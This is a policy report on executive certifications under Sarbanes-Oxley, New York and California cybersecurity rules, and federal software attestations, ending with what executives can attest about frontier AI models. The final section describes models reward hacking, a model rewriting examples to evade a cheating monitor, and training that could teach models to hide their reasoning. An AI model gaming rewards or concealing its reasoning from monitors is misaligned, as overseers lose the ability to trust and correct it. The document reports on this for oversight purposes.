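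Requiring signatures might even discourage employees from reporting fraud. In one experiment, participants considered a case in which a superior had committed fraud. Those who learned that the superior had signed a sub-certification felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud, and were less inclined to report it, than participants whose case didn't include one.

### How investors reacted in 2002

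The closest thing to a clean test came just before the Act. On 27 June 2002, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. For 688 of the companies, the deadline was 14 August. According to *SEC staff completes processing of CEO, CFO statements*, the SEC found that officers at 16 of these (2.3 percent) had not given the required certification, and its chairman, Harvey Pitt, said the procedures "had the desired effect". His claim was based on how many officers had signed, which does not show whether the accounts were accurate.

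Researchers looked at share prices. If investors had doubted a company's accounts, a sworn statement from its executives should have reassured them and raised the price. The usual method is to predict each share's return on a given day from its past relationship to the market, then subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the "abnormal return".

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies with the August deadline and found no significant abnormal return either when executives certified or when they missed the deadline. They concluded that certification was a "non-event". Haslem told Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, that investors had already worked out which companies were good or bad, and that certification "imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit".

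The first of Haslem's points fits the evidence well. The companies that failed to certify were all in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicised accounting problems, so investors had little to learn from a missing signature. The second point goes beyond the study, which measured neither the cost of certifying nor the honesty of the accounts companies published afterwards.

Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, got a different result for banks. Investors might learn more from a sworn statement about a bank than from one about a retailer, because outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank's loans are worth and a bank can change its trading positions quickly. The order covered 44 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Hirtle studied 40 of them, leaving out four that mainly did other business.

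On the day each bank certified, its shares gained an average of only 20 to 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than predicted, which was not statistically significant. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained 220 to 245, and banks that had not yet certified also rose that day. Hirtle suggested that investors took the first two signatures as a sign that other banks would sign too. When she added each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on the day it certified, the total was 85 to 100 basis points, which was statistically significant. For a bank worth $10 billion, that would be $85 million to $100 million.

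The larger figure depends heavily on a single day, 31 July, which was the day after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law. Hirtle has good evidence against the suspicion that something else, such as the Act, moved bank shares. The 25 next-largest bank holding companies, which the order did not cover, had no significant abnormal returns on the same dates, although the Act applied to public companies of every size. She also found similar gains at the 15 banks that had not filed a quarterly report on the day they certified, so news in those reports probably did not cause the result. In the following year, analysts disagreed less about the certifying banks' future earnings.

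Two other studies of the order reached different results. Griffin and Lont's *Taking the Oath* found that share prices became more volatile around certification but, according to Hirtle, found no significant abnormal returns. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose executives certified, not just banks. The disagreement among studies of the same event suggests that any general effect was small enough that finding it depended on the researchers' methods.

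All of these studies measure whether investors trusted the accounts more, not whether the accounts became more honest. The order also covered reports for periods that had mostly ended before anyone knew executives would have to swear to them, so a lasting effect on honesty would have to show up in later accounts.

### Accounts after 2002

Later studies mostly look for signs that managers manipulated earnings. When Tarrant Mills ships food in December and gets paid in February, its December profit includes money it has not yet received. Accountants call such adjustments accruals. Many accruals rest on estimates, so managers can use them to inflate profit. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals should be and treat a large difference from the reported accruals as a possible sign of manipulation.

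*Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?* (Mastrolia, 2009) used this method to test sections 302 and 906 specifically. Quarterly reporting improved at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively before the Act. Certification ought to affect these companies most, but their figures would probably have become more normal anyway, since an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

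Managers may also have changed how they manipulated reported profit. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in a 2008 article in *The Accounting Review* that manipulation through accruals increased until the Act passed and then declined. As it declined, companies began to rely more on real business decisions that raised reported profit, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive can truthfully certify accounts that reflect those decisions, so certification would do little to stop them.

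An abstract listed by ScienceGate compares section 302 with section 404, which requires an annual report on a company's internal controls and, at larger companies, an outside auditor's opinion on them. The study used bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, which tends to widen when traders suspect that others know more than they do. Spreads fell permanently at about 70 percent of the sampled companies after section 302 took effect, but at only 30 percent after section 404 did. This would be strong evidence for the signature, which is much cheaper than an audit, if section 302 caused the falls. But spreads were also narrowing because US exchanges had recently started quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar and trading was becoming more electronic. Section 302 also came first, so the falls that followed it may reflect whatever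 else restored confidence after the scandals.

Evidence about the controls themselves is less favourable to signatures. According to Compliance Week, the research firm Glass Lewis found in 2005 that nearly every company reporting a deficiency under section 404 had earlier certified under section 302 that its controls worked. The most likely explanation is that officers had signed without testing the controls as thoroughly as section 404 required. Some controls may also have deteriorated in between, and many companies were confused about which controls the section 302 certification covered.

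Executives sometimes sign statements that disclose problems at their companies. More than 250 companies disclosed a serious weakness in their controls under section 302 between August 2002 and November 2004, when the audits were only just starting. Audit Analytics counted 104 companies that reported ineffective controls under the section in 2010 and 261 in 2015. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, also increased for several years after the Act and peaked in 2006. An increase in either figure could mean that companies were making more mistakes or admitting more of them, so neither is a good measure of honesty.

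The effect of certification is hard to separate from the effects of the rest of the Act, which also created a board to oversee auditors, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, strengthened audit committees and lengthened prison sentences for fraud. Section 302 also took effect for all public companies at about the same time, so there was no similar group of companies without it to compare them with. The SEC's June order did treat large and small companies differently, but only for about two months.

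Honest companies may also be more willing to sign, which makes comparisons between signers and non-signers misleading. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their income. If their managers were already more careful, requiring other companies to sign would not produce the same difference.

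India offers a more useful comparison because a 2013 law made executives certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. To look slightly more profitable, companies sometimes round their income up, for example from 298 million rupees to 300 million. This leaves too many zeros and too few nines in the second digit. After the law, that pattern disappeared from annual income, but quarterly income showed no such improvement. Certification may explain the difference, but so may the law's stricter rules for auditors, who concentrate on annual accounts.

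Critics of the Act have complained mostly about other provisions. Romano, a Yale law professor, argued (2005) that the Act would do little to protect investors, partly because studies had found no link between independent audit committees and company performance. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that the Act was "a costly compliance architecture". Heuggested reassessing the auditor's opinion under section 404 and giving more weight to officers' certifications. Relying less on the auditor and more on certifications would save money, but if Glass Lewis was right, companies would also discover fewer of their weaknesses.

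### The Scrushy trial

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. The case concerned a $2.7 billion overstatement of earnings, and observers had considered it among the strongest against a chief executive, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. PBS reported that fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty and that five former finance chiefs testified against him. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on all 36 counts.

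Only one of those counts was for false certification. In *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (Los Angeles Times, 2005), John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia, said that jurors with some financial experience in a neutral city would have convicted quickly. Scrushy was a well-known local philanthropist, and HealthSouth was still in business. Charna Sherman, a defence lawyer, thought the verdict showed that the Act was weaker than Congress had intended.

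Coffee's view is more persuasive, because the certification count depended on the rest of the case. Jurors who didn't believe that Scrushy knew about the fraud couldn't find that he had knowingly certified false accounts. One lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* called the false-certification charge "just another variation" on the fraud charge. Another thought that jurors would have struggled to focus on it in a 37-page verdict form.

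The charge had already led to convictions at HealthSouth, where two of the former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to offences that included false certification. A federal jury convicted Scrushy of bribery in an unrelated case, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Alabama Governor Don Siegelman, Former HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Convicted* (2006). In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower civil standard of proof, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion over the HealthSouth fraud.

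### How often the government uses the certifications

There seems to be no official count of section 906 prosecutions, but everyone who has looked describes them as rare. Madigan, in *SOX*, found that only a handful of cases under the Act reached court in its first four years. A decade after the Act passed, *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley* (2012) relayed one reason from a Wall Street Journal report. A lawyer named Cardona said that after a jury acquitted two hedge-fund managers from the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2009, the government began to doubt that it could persuade juries to convict in complex financial cases.

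Those doubts were reasonable. *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) examines 60 criminal cases over mortgage securities and the rigging of interest rates and currency markets. Judges imposed prison sentences in only 13 of them. These were not certification cases, but they involved the same difficulty of proving what a senior person knew.

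Prosecutors also have little reason to use section 906. To convict a chief executive of false certification, they must prove that the executive knew the accounts were false. With that proof, they can usually charge fraud as well, which carries up to 25 years in prison.

The SEC has an easier task, because its civil rule also covers officers who are negligent. It has hardly used the rule that way. Steinberg and Steinberg (*Unflexed Muscle*, 2025) reviewed more than two decades of cases and found that enforcement against executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was "nearly nonexistent". In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they reported that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs between 2020 and 2024. It filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year alone. The SEC had never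 brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and had apparently brought only one solely over a knowingly false certification. In nearly every other case, it added the certification claim to a fraud claim.

Steinberg and Steinberg attribute the low number of cases to a deliberate policy of sparing senior executives. Legal doubts may also have contributed. In the SEC's case against Angelo Mozilo, who had run the mortgage lender Countrywide, a trial judge ruled that a false certification was not a separate violation. Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011) suggested that the ruling had deterred the agency. But the number of cases stayed low even after the Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *SEC v. Jensen* in 2016.

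Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a civil case in which the SEC alleged that a chief executive had signed both a filing and its certification without reading either. The company's accounts were also wildly inaccurate, but Posner notes that the SEC could bring the same charge in much milder circumstances. Section 302 would have required Paul Renner, the invented officer who signed without checking, to certify that he had reviewed the report. That certification would have been false whatever he believed about the report's contents.

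The Act also has a penalty that does not depend on a signature. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, section 304 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer repay any bonus they received in the 12 months after the company first published those accounts, along with any profits from selling its shares in that period. In *Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit held that they must repay even if the misconduct was someone else's, so the SEC doesn't have to prove what either officer knew.

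Rare enforcement doesn't prove that certification fails to deter fraud, because there would also be few cases if the penalty frightened executives into complying. Certification could also change behaviour without any prosecution, by making officers ask more questions before they sign.

### Does signing itself make people honest?

Some people have hoped that signing a statement reminds people of their own standards just as they are tempted to lie. Shu, Mazar and colleagues seemed to confirm this in 2012 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that most forms ask for a signature too late, at the bottom, after the person has decided whether to lie.

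In the paper's first experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a mock tax form. Some signed a declaration of honesty at the top, some at the bottom, and some not at all. Of those who signed at the top, 37 percent exaggerated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom and 64 percent of those who did not sign. A second laboratory experiment also found less cheating among those who signed at the top. The paper also reported a field test of 13,488 policies at a car insurer, whose customers had a reason to understate their mileage because driving less could lower their premiums. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10 percent more than those who signed at the bottom.

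Several government agencies adopted the idea. But in 2020, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, including all five people who wrote the original paper, reported that they could not reproduce the result. They ran five variations of the experiment with 4,559 participants in total, then repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235. Signing at the top made no difference in any of the six experiments. They also noticed that the average odometer readings of the insurer's two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, which should not have happened if the insurer had assigned customers at random.

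In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. In the data, nearly as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, nobody had driven more than 50,000, and the new odometer readings showed none of the rounding people do when they write down such numbers. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023, the blog published evidence that someone had also tampered with the data from the first laboratory experiment.

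These experiments bear only on the psychological argument for signatures. Nearly all of them compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom, so the failed replications don't show that a signature has no effect. The participants reported on themselves, usually for a few dollars, and faced no penalty for lying. A chief executive vouches for other people's work, has weeks to look into it, and can go to prison for a knowing lie. The replications give lawmakers good reason not to expect signing to make an executive feel more obliged to be honest, but they did not test whether legal liability makes an executive check the accounts before signing.

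## What has happened where executives attest to cybersecurity and privacy compliance?

Most of the evidence comes from New York, where the financial regulator has found false cybersecurity certifications at a series of companies since 2021. The companies paid the penalties, not the people who signed. California will make executives sign privacy and cybersecurity filings under penalty of perjury, but the first filings are not due until April 2028. The federal government began collecting attestations from software makers in 2024 and dropped the requirement in January 2026.

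These filings resemble SB 1047's statement of compliance more closely than company accounts do. Accountants have long-established rules for what accurate accounts contain, but security specialists still disagree about how much protection is enough, and attackers keep finding new methods. The signer also vouches for technical details that few executives could check themselves, such as the settings on thousands of computers.

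### New York's choice between certifying and admitting a gap

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other financial companies. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, took effect in March 2017, and companies filed their first annual certifications in February 2018. The regulation's requirements include reporting serious incidents within 72 hours and using multi-factor authentication, in which users log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone.

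Until 2023, the filing had to certify that the company "is in compliance". According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a company that discovered any gap could not certify for that year, no matter how minor the gap was or how quickly staff closed it. For example, if an insurer had found in March that a dozen contractors had been able to open their email with only a password for nine days, and had fixed the fault that afternoon, its security chief still could not truthfully have certified compliance for that year.

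Filing no certification would also have been risky for Penrose. National Law Review's *New York Department of Financial Services Announces a $1.9 Million Settlement* (2023) describes a case in which the department faulted an insurance agency for improperly certifying compliance for 2020 and for filing no certification for 2018 and 2019.

The department gave companies a way out in November 2023. Under the amended section 500.17(b), in NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), a company must file one of two documents by 15 April each year:

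- **A certification** that it "materially complied" with the regulation during the previous calendar year, based on records good enough to demonstrate this.
- **An acknowledgement** that it did not materially comply. The company must identify every section it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of each failure, and either give a timeline for fixing the problems or confirm that it has fixed them.

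Data Protection Report's *NYDFS finalizes cybersecurity rule amendments* (2023) quotes the department as intending to let companies certify if they had materially complied. Penrose could therefore probably certify despite its nine-day gap. If 400 employees had used only passwords for eight months, it should file the acknowledgement instead. Many real gaps will fall between these two, and companies have to judge which are material.

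The amendment also requires two signatures on whichever document the company files, one from its highest-ranking executive and one from its chief information security officer, or from the senior officer in charge of cybersecurity if it has no such post. JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* describes this as part of the department's effort to hold senior officers accountable. Requiring both signatures also partly solves the problem of powerful signers who lack first-hand knowledge, because the security chief knows the systems and the chief executive controls the budget. If the security chief thinks a gap is material and the chief executive doesn't, they have to resolve the disagreement before they can both sign either document.

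The company must keep the supporting records for five years, including its own list of systems that needed material improvement and its plans for fixing them. An investigator can then compare the signed statement with the records the signers had at the time.

The department can still penalise a failure that a company has acknowledged, and the acknowledgement gives it a signed description of that failure. But in setting a penalty it must consider the company's good faith, whether the violation was deliberate, and whether the company gave false or misleading information. Penrose should therefore pay less if it admits a gap than if it certifies compliance and examiners then find the gap, though the regulation does not specify how much less. A company that thought examiners were unlikely to check might still prefer to certify.

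### False certifications in New York

The table lists settlements in which the department found a false or improper certification.

| Company | Date | Main failures | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities | April 2021 | No multi-factor authentication for some users; two incidents not reported to the department in time | $3 million |
| First Unum and Paul Revere | 2021 | Gaps in multi-factor authentication | $1.8 million |
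| Carnival | June 2022 | Inadequate staff training; four incidents in three years | $5 million |
| Robinhood Crypto | August 2022 | Weak cybersecurity and anti-money-laundering programmes | $30 million |
| An insurance agency | Reported January 2023 | Incomplete multi-factor authentication; missing audit trails | $1.9 million |
| Healthplex | August 2025 | No multi-factor authentication on email; incident reported more than four months late | $2 million |
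| Eight car insurers | October 2025 | Weak controls on online quotation tools | $19 million in total |

National Securities, a brokerage and insurance firm, was the first company that the department publicly faulted for a false annual certification, according to Alston & Bird. Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* (2021) says the firm certified compliance for 2018 although it had not fully set up multi-factor authentication and had not told the department about an incident that April. The firm had told four states' attorneys general about the same incident, so someone there may not have connected it with the certification.

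The companies paid in all of these cases. Carnival's security chief had personally certified compliance for 2018, 2019 and 2020 (Clifford Chance, 2022), but the cruise company paid the $5 million and gave up its New York insurance licences. Robinhood Crypto could not pass its penalty on to an insurer (Insurance Journal, 2022). Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series* warns that a person who signs a false certification could be personally liable, but none of these settlements required a signer to pay.

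It is hard to tell how much the false certifications added to the penalties, because the published figures cover all of a company's violations. Robinhood's $30 million was partly for failures in its money laundering controls. Carnival paid New York $5 million, compared with the $1.25 million it had agreed to pay 45 states a day earlier for telling victims too late about a breach, but New York had also found weaknesses in Carnival's security programme.

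The department has penalised companies for certifications that look like honest mistakes. First Unum, an insurer, had set up multi-factor authentication, but a configuration error let users bypass it from more internet addresses than the company had intended. First Unum certified that it was compliant. Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities* suggests that many people at large organisations would find such an error understandable, but that the department will not tolerate certifications it regards as false.

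The same mistake would not have been perjury under SB 1047's drafts. New York can be stricter because it fines a company instead of jailing a person. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules* (2021) gives one legal basis for such fines, a section of the state's Banking Law that allows a penalty for a report with false or misleading information.

The department did allege that First American, a title insurer, knew of material deficiencies in its security when it certified compliance for 2017, 2018 and 2019. It first charged the company in July 2020 and expanded the charges in March 2021. According to Akin Gump's account of the charges, the manager who ran the company's programme for finding and fixing security flaws had testified that he had "no technical skills relating to cybersecurity". The company promoted him a month later. The department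 also alleged that the security chief had not told the board how bad the programme was. First American settled in November 2023 for $1 million, less than National Securities had paid.

If those allegations were accurate, neither the board nor anyone else who relied on that manager's work had good reason to believe the certification. Signed assurances from subordinates would not have helped much, because the manager could have honestly signed one without understanding what was wrong.

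The false certifications also continued for years. Carnival filed three in a row, and Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, filed four, for 2018 to 2021 (Pillsbury's *NYDFS Penalty Cybersecurity Regs*). In most of these cases, the department looked closely only after a breach. *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* describes how the car insurers came to its attention after attackers took driving licence numbers and dates of birth from their websites.

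The department found problems at other companies during routine examinations. In 2019, an employee of Residential Mortgage Services, a lender in Maine, repeatedly used her phone to approve login requests she had not made, which let an intruder into her email. The company blocked the intruder but did not check whose data was in the mailbox. It then certified compliance for 2019, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*. The department learned of the breach during an examination 18 months after it happened, and the company paid $1.5 million.

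In these cases, some companies certified compliance year after year while missing protections that the regulation required in fairly plain terms. The cases don't show how often certifications are false, or whether the requirement has made companies more secure. If staff fixed a gap because the chief executive refused to sign until they did, no settlement would record that.

The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) doesn't always fault a company's certification when it might. Appel (2026), in *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses*, reported settlements in November 2026 with Rocket Mortgage and Nationstar Mortgage. Data Governance Signal's *NYDFS settles with Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper for $6.75m* lists the sections the companies breached. The certification rule is not among them, even though Rocket Mortgage had gaps in its multi-factor authentication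 and examiners learned of six email break-ins only when they visited in October 2021. The department may have wanted a quick settlement or thought a certification finding would add little.

It is also not yet clear how well the 2023 choice works, because most of the known false certifications covered years before companies could file an acknowledgement, and investigations take several years to reach a settlement.

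### California brings perjury back for privacy

On 22 September 2025, a state office approved new regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *CCPA Regulations on Cybersecurity Risk Assessments* (2025)). They require an executive to sign two kinds of filing under penalty of perjury. California had removed the words "under penalty of perjury" from SB 1047 thirteen months before the approval. A week after it, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which does not require a signature.

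The first filing concerns risk assessments, which a business must complete before it uses personal information in certain ways, such as for targeted advertising. The business must then send the California Privacy Protection Agency a summary of its assessments and an attestation that it completed them. Skadden's *California's Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* (2026) points out that the initial submission, due on 1 April 2028, covers assessments done in 2026 and 2027, so companies cannot wait until 2028 to start. After that, the filing is due every April for the previous year's assessments, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*.

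The second filing concerns cybersecurity audits. Businesses that need one include those with annual revenue above about $26 million that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers (Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026)). An independent auditor must examine the company's security every year, and an executive must certify to the agency that the company completed the audit. Alston & Bird (2026) gives the first deadlines:

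| Annual revenue | First audit certification due |
|---|---|
| Above $100 million | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 1 April 2029 |
| Below $50 million | 1 April 2030 |

The signer must belong to the executive management team, be responsible for the company's compliance with the audit rules, and know enough about the audit to give accurate information. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the company does not have to give the agency the audit report. An executive at Penrose Mutual could therefore truthfully certify that the company had completed its audit even if the auditor had found sixty servers without basic security updates, and the agency would have to ask for the report to learn about them.

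The California filings are much safer to sign than the ones in SB 1047's drafts, which covered nearly all the developer's safety duties. Whether an auditor finished an audit is a matter of fact that the executive can check by reading the report. The risk assessment filing is somewhat harder to attest to because a summary of privacy risks includes judgements, but the executive is vouching for what the company assessed, not promising that the risks are acceptable.

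Law firms have mostly given the affected businesses practical advice. Baker McKenzie's *Now It's Personal* calls the consequences for the signer "potentially significant" and suggests that executives collect sub-certifications from department managers, as they do for company accounts. Alston & Bird tells clients to choose their signers early and make sure they know enough to sign accurately. This advice is much calmer than the 2024 warnings that developers could go to prison, although the formula and the crime are the same. The narrower wording probably explains part of the difference. The firms were also telling clients how to comply with a rule California had already adopted, whereas SB 1047's critics were trying to stop a bill.

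Some AI companies will also have to file. Skadden lists using personal information to train automated decision-making technology among the activities that require a risk assessment. If Northfield AI, the invented developer, trained such a system on personal information, in 2028 one of its executives would have to sign, under penalty of perjury, a filing about the privacy risks. California would not require any executive to sign a statement about whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

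### The federal software form

The federal government used its buying power, rather than a licence or a privacy law, to obtain attestations. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies to get a statement from software makers before using their products. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* explains that the maker had to attest that it followed certain secure development practices set out by NIST. These practices cover how a company builds software, such as how it protects the computers on which its engineers write code.

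OMB and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, released a standard form in March 2024. The software maker's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign it. A deliberate lie on the form could be a federal crime under section 1001, the general law against false statements to the government.

Under the form's rules, a software maker that could not attest to every practice could identify the missing ones and give the agency a plan for adopting them. But the agency then had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Admitting a gap therefore created work for the agency, which might have preferred a competitor that attested to every practice.

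Checking the attestations was the weakest part of the system. Each agency collected forms for the software it used, and few agencies had staff who could inspect how a supplier wrote code. In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to write the attestation into federal procurement rules and told CISA to check a sample of attestations against supporting evidence. President Trump cancelled those instructions in June 2025, before the checks could produce a record. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry took the withdrawal of the procurement rule as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

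OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director, Russell Vought, wrote that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. He also wrote that the policy had kept agencies from developing requirements for their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware.

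Vought had a point in calling the process unproven, since nobody had checked the attestations systematically, but his own administration had cancelled the plan to check them. The complaint about hardware is a reason to add a hardware requirement while keeping the software one.

Not everyone in the industry considered the form a burden. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, wrote that SAFECode, the software security group he directs, "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome". SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. He argued that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements and produce the evidence through its normal work. That is probably true of the large software companies in SAFECode, but a supplier with ten employees might have had to create new procedures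 before signing.

Agencies may still use the form, and their heads remain responsible for checking the security of what they buy. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), they should base these checks on a risk assessment. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this ad hoc approach will create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. A supplier that once signed one form might now have to answer different questions from each agency.

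### Gaps, records and examiners

The three schemes differ most in how a company can admit a problem, what evidence it must have, and whether anyone looks.

| | New York | California | Federal form, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Highest-ranking executive and security chief | Member of the executive management team | Chief executive or an authorised employee |
| What they assert | Material compliance in the previous year, or the lack of it | Completion of the risk assessments or the audit | Use of listed development practices |
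| How a company admits a gap | Signed acknowledgement to the regulator | Auditor's report, which stays with the company | Plan to fix it, plus an extension for the agency |
| Evidence | Supporting records, kept for five years | Risk assessments and an independent audit | Little unless the agency asked for more |
| Who checks | The department's examiners | The auditor, and the agency if it investigates | The agency using the software |

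SB 1047 would have had the same problem as New York's old rule. Its final text called for a "statement of compliance" and provided no alternative for a developer that had broken a duty. If Calder Systems, the invented developer, had released a model in March without a required test and run the test in June, its officer could not have truthfully stated that the company had complied. Filing nothing would have been another violation. She could have sent the Attorney General a statement listing the exception, but the bill didn't say whether that would count. An acknowledgement like New York's would have given her a document she could honestly sign, and the Attorney General would have learned about the late test.

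New York's experience suggests that requiring companies to keep records does not by itself prevent improper certifications. The old version of the rule already required companies to keep the evidence behind a certification for five years, yet Carnival and Healthplex filed improper certifications year after year. Records help investigators once an inquiry is under way, but they have little effect on a company that doesn't expect to be investigated.

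The department has more reason to ask questions than California's Attorney General would have had under SB 1047. It licenses the companies it supervises, sends examiners to them and can make them give up their licences. The Attorney General would have received statements from a few developers but would have had no examiners to send to them. SB 1047 relied on an annual outside audit instead.

Cyberattacks also prompted much of the checking in New York. Email break-ins and ransomware are common, so a company with weak security has a fair chance of suffering an incident that leads to an investigation, and investigators can then compare its certifications with its systems. The catastrophes that SB 1047 covered are supposed to be extremely rare, so a developer could file a false statement about a dangerous model every year without an incident ever exposing it. That makes it more important for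 someone to examine the evidence before anything goes wrong.

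## What can an executive truthfully attest about a frontier model?

An executive can truthfully attest that her staff took certain steps and that specific tests gave certain results. She can't know that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. At most, she can state that she believes the risk is acceptable and explain why, and well-informed people may still disagree. Investigators can therefore check process attestations (that staff took specified steps) much more easily than outcome attestations (that a result holds, such as a model posing no unreasonable risk). Claims that a safeguard works fall somewhere in between.

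### Steps, safeguards and harms

Examples of all these claims appear in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk that its model Claude Mythos Preview will take harmful actions on its own.

Anthropic wrote that before training the model, it checked the training tasks for flaws, such as ways to earn a high score without doing the work. This statement describes a step Anthropic took, and an investigator could confirm it from dated logs and interviews with the people who ran the check. But confirming that the check took place doesn't show that it was effective. Anthropic had not measured how many flaws the check caught, and it knew that some had got through.

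Evidence that a safeguard works usually comes from trying to defeat it. Anthropic used software to watch for cheating during training and tested a key part of it on realistic examples. It reliably caught about 90 percent of them. When Anthropic had the model rewrite some examples to make them harder to spot, none escaped after a single attempt, but about 40 percent did when the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the software's reasoning. An officer could truthfully report these figures, but "the monitoring works" would be harder to defend, because its truth depends on how much effort goes into hiding the cheating. Anthropic considered the 50-attempt test unrealistically severe, but a regulator might disagree.

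Anthropic also judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It based this partly on its experience with earlier models, but gave that experience less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than its predecessors. Later events would do little to settle whether the judgement was right, because even very different estimates of a small risk predict almost the same thing. An expert who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 a year would expect a year without one 99 percent of the time, and an expert who put it at 1 in 10,000 would expect the same 99.99 percent of the time.

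Some procedural requirements contain a judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule from Google's framework that allows the company to release certain powerful models only after a governance body finds the safety case "adequate". A safety case is the written argument that a model is safe enough. An officer could check the minutes and attest that the body made this finding, but if she attested that the safety case was adequate, she would be vouching for the argument itself.

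### A fault that affected three models

Even a careful officer can be wrong about a step in a model's training. Developers train models partly by giving them tasks, scoring their attempts with software and adjusting the models to earn higher scores. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of cheating. If the scoring software can also read the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out what it is really doing. Anthropic tries to prevent this.

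In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let scoring software read Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 percent of episodes in one stage of training. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

Anthropic had already reported a separate and much smaller error of this kind in Opus 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An officer signing a statement about that model could have disclosed the smaller error and sincerely but wrongly believed it was the only one, because nobody had found the larger one.

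Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought that someone who inspected 100 random samples would probably have found the larger error, provided they knew what to look for. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random episodes include no faulty ones is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it.

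An officer should therefore be wary of attesting that something never happened during training. The statement "We did not train on the model's reasoning" covers millions of events that nobody watched. A statement about a specific check is safer. Redwood Research suggests altering only the reasoning in randomly chosen episodes and checking whether the score changes. If Northfield AI, the invented developer, did this for 5,000 episodes and found no effect, Ruth Adler, its chief technology officer, could attest to that result. She could also say, with about 95 percent confidence, that the fault affected fewer than 0.06 percent of episodes, though an error as rare as Anthropic's smaller one might still have gone undetected.

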